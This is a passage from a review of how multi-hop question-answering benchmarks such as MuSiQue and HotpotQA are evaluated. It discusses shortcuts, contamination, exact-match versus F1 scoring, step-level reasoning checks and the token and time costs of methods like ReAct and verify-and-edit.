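Scores from different papers may also come from different document collections, even when the dataset name is the same. A smaller collection gives a system fewer wrong paragraphs to choose from. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) searches about 84,000 paragraphs for MuSiQue questions and 5.2 million Wikipedia articles for HotpotQA questions. It follows the procedure from the IRCoT paper, but IRCoT's MuSiQue collection had 139,416 paragraphs.

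### Questions that need only one hop

Even a fair comparison may not measure multi-hop reasoning if the questions can be answered without it. One question in Ye and Durrett's prompts asks for the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press. One gold paragraph names Keith Murdoch as the founder, and the other describes Murdoch as a journalist born in 1885. If no other journalist appears in the supplied text, a model can answer "1885" without reading anything about the news agency.

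*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) adds documents to HotpotQA that make this kind of shortcut ambiguous. In the Murdoch example, the added paragraphs describe journalists born in 1895 and 1896, so the model has to identify who founded the agency. A model designed to reason in two hops was more robust to these additions than the baseline, even without training on them.

The added paragraphs guard against shortcuts only in tests that include them. Zhao and colleagues reused the questions without the accompanying paragraphs, so the model couldn't take shortcuts through supplied text, but it could still guess from its general knowledge.

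Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts when they built MuSiQue. Before joining two single-hop questions, they hid the bridge entity in the second question and checked whether a trained model could still answer it. In the Lost Gravity example, the second question becomes "In what country is [hidden] based?" If the model could still answer, the first hop was unnecessary and they dropped the pair. They also dropped pairs if a model could answer the first question without its paragraph.

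MuSiQue includes distracting paragraphs chosen to resemble the ones containing the evidence, and none of the single-hop questions in its test set appear in its training set. A model that could read only one paragraph at a time scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on the two other datasets. A second version of MuSiQue includes questions with some of the evidence removed, where the right response is to recognise that the text does not answer the question.

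These checks used models from 2021, which had far less factual knowledge than current ones. In the more recent REALHOP test, about 73% of correct MuSiQue answers stayed correct after a gold passage was removed. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model made every hop, even though MuSiQue is harder to answer by a shortcut than HotpotQA.

### Memorised questions and bad labels

Anyone can download the development questions and answers for all three datasets, so a model trained after their release may have seen them. This is called contamination, and it differs from knowing the facts. A model that learned from Wikipedia that Mack Rides is German can use that knowledge elsewhere, while one that memorised "Lost Gravity, Germany" from a dataset gives the same answer but may know nothing about Mack Rides.

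In the PAR2-RAG experiments, OpenAI's o3 answered 79.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly without search, compared with 41.8% for GPT-4.1. Better reasoning, broader knowledge and memorised questions could each have contributed, but the score doesn't show how much each did.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between methods run on the same model. It most helps direct answering and chain-of-thought, which depend on the model's memory, and this makes searching look less useful than it is.

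One way around the problem is to alter the facts behind the questions, as researchers did for some of MQuAKE, so that reciting the old answer counts as a mistake. But building such a set is error-prone. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) remade MQuAKE in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, and argue that research on changed facts can't advance without more reliable tests.

Some HotpotQA answers are also out of date, and some questions have more than one defensible answer. Such flaws make very high scores harder to interpret. The first stage of PAR2-RAG reached 91.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and at that level a few percent of bad labels could matter as much as the difference between two methods.

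### When the measure picks the winner

Exact-match scoring can make a difference in style look like a difference in accuracy. Wu and Cardie asked GPT-4o-mini the same 500 HotpotQA questions with two versions of a direct-answering prompt. Its exact-match score was 28.4% when they told it to give the shortest possible answer and 0% when they simply asked for an answer. F1 fell from 41.8% to 11.1%. The model could presumably answer about as many questions correctly with either prompt, but its full sentences never matched the labels.

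A method can therefore gain from rules about the form of an answer. The MuSiQue version of *State-Centric Decision Process* rejects answers longer than 15 words and non-numeric answers to questions that begin with "when". These rules are sensible, but they would also help a baseline that lacks them.

Sun and Kazakov compare their method with HopRAG, an earlier system that links related passages. On every dataset, exact match favours one system and F1 favours the other:

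| Dataset | KGEIR, exact match (%) | HopRAG, exact match (%) | KGEIR, F1 | HopRAG, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 44.5 | 42.2 | 53.1 | 54.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1 | 61.1 | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| HotpotQA | 63.2 | 62.0 | 73.8 | 76.1 |

The lenient measure in *Search-in-the-Chain* would accept "either Germany or the Netherlands" as an answer to the Lost Gravity question. An LLM judge can reject that answer and still accept a correct full sentence, which exact match would reject, so it is better for comparing methods that write in different styles.

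Ye and Durrett marked their HotpotQA answers by hand, because F1 gives "United States" no credit when the label is "US". Two markers agreed closely on a shared set of 100 answers (Cohen's kappa 0.84). But hand marking makes their scores hard to compare with the exact-match scores that Zhao and colleagues reported on the same questions.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Scoring final answers, even perfectly, doesn't show how the model reached them. Yao and colleagues read a sample of PaLM's correct HotpotQA answers and found that 14% of those from chain-of-thought rested on false facts or faulty reasoning.

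The problem seems much smaller when the model has the passages. For one set of prompt examples, Ye and Durrett marked 155 of 250 answers as correct and 199 explanations as factual, and the two verdicts disagreed on 50 questions. These figures are enough to work out the overlap. If r is the number of correct answers with factual explanations, then

(155 − r) + (199 − r) = 50, so r = 152

Only three of the 155 correct answers came with a false explanation, but 47 of the 95 wrong answers came with a factually accurate one. Someone who checked only the facts would have approved about half of the wrong answers. The comparison with PaLM is rough, because Yao and colleagues counted faulty reasoning as well as false facts.

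Step-level measures try to capture what the final score misses. The most useful ones need different kinds of annotation:

| Measure | Share of questions or steps it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete retrieval | Questions for which the search returned every gold passage | Labelled passages (all three datasets) |
| Bridge accuracy | Questions with the right bridge entity | Intermediate answers (MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA) |
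| Strict accuracy | Questions with the right final answer and every intermediate answer right | The same |
| Factuality | Steps that agree with a source | A person or an automatic fact-checker |

Under strict accuracy, the ReAct run that attributed the dictator game to the wrong Israeli researcher would get no credit, however leniently its final answer was judged. But strict accuracy can also be unfair, because a model may reach the right answer by a valid route that the dataset's creators did not anticipate, or handle a step correctly without writing it down.

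Counting steps can reveal skipped or combined hops that final-answer scores don't show. *Search-in-the-Chain* reports that chain-of-thought without search averaged 2.25 steps on two-hop MuSiQue questions, 2.23 on three-hop questions and 2.19 on four-hop questions. Since the average didn't rise with the number of hops, many of the four-hop chains must have skipped hops or packed several into one step.

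Human checks of reasoning are only reliable if the people making them agree. Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 when Ye and Durrett judged whether explanations matched a supplied text. It was 0.43 for the two volunteers who assessed Chain-of-Knowledge and 0.25 for Zhao's two volunteers, who assessed verify-and-edit. Both pairs of volunteers used web searches to help them decide which of two chains was more factual. Checking a claim against a fixed text is clearly easier, and quicker than searching, which took Zhao's volunteers about 1.5 minutes per question. At that rate, one person would need almost eight hours to check all 308 HotpotQA questions once.

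### What current models' scores tell us

Researchers still test new models on the three standard datasets, and also on newer ones that are harder in particular ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.1% on Omanic with chain-of-thought. TAEC averaged 66.8% over the three sets of page images.

Scores like these mainly measure a whole system, including the model, retriever, search limit and prompt. The model often matters most. In the PAR2-RAG experiments, switching from GPT-4.1 to o3 raised direct-answering scores by far more than the roughly one point gained by asking o3 for a chain of thought.

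We can judge a prompting method only by comparing scores that use the same model and search tool. On the image sets, for example, ReAct beat a single search by less than a point on average. A high score from a model with built-in search is even weaker evidence about ReAct, since training may have taught the model when to search without any examples in the prompt.

### What an answer costs

Zhao and colleagues estimate that editing one FEVER claim costs $0.014 with verify-and-edit and that ReAct costs $0.017. At the price they paid, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, that is 700 and 850 tokens. Li and colleagues report a much larger difference, 286 tokens per claim for verify-and-edit and 848 for ReAct. The two estimates for verify-and-edit agree if the lower one is an average over all claims, since the method edits about 40% of them:

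0.4 × 700 = 280

If so, the average leaves almost no room for the five chains that verify-and-edit samples before it decides whether to edit. For HotpotQA, Li and colleagues report 630 tokens for verify-and-edit, 787 for Chain-of-Knowledge and 1,638 for ReAct. The same doubt applies here.

*Search-in-the-Chain* separates the words that the model reads from those it writes:

| Method | Words read | Words written | Seconds per question |
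|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with self-consistency as fallback | 938 | 110 | 8.25 |
| Verify-and-edit | 565 | 307 | 13.90 |
| *Search-in-the-Chain* | 390 | 189 | 8.52 |

Verify-and-edit reads less than the ReAct combination but writes nearly three times as much, and it takes longer. Which one is cheaper depends on the price of writing. If a written word costs k times as much as a word read, the two methods cost the same when

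938 + 110k = 565 + 307k, so k ≈ 1.9

Zhao and colleagues paid the same price for input and output tokens, which favours verify-and-edit. Many providers now charge several times more for output than for input, and at those prices the ReAct combination would be cheaper.

Methods can also rank differently by number of model calls than by running time. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, Wu and Cardie report that Reasoning Court made 8.8 calls per question and took 10.6 seconds, while the ReAct combination made 9.8 calls and took 9.5 seconds. Samples for a vote can run at the same time, whereas a judge has to wait for both agents to finish.
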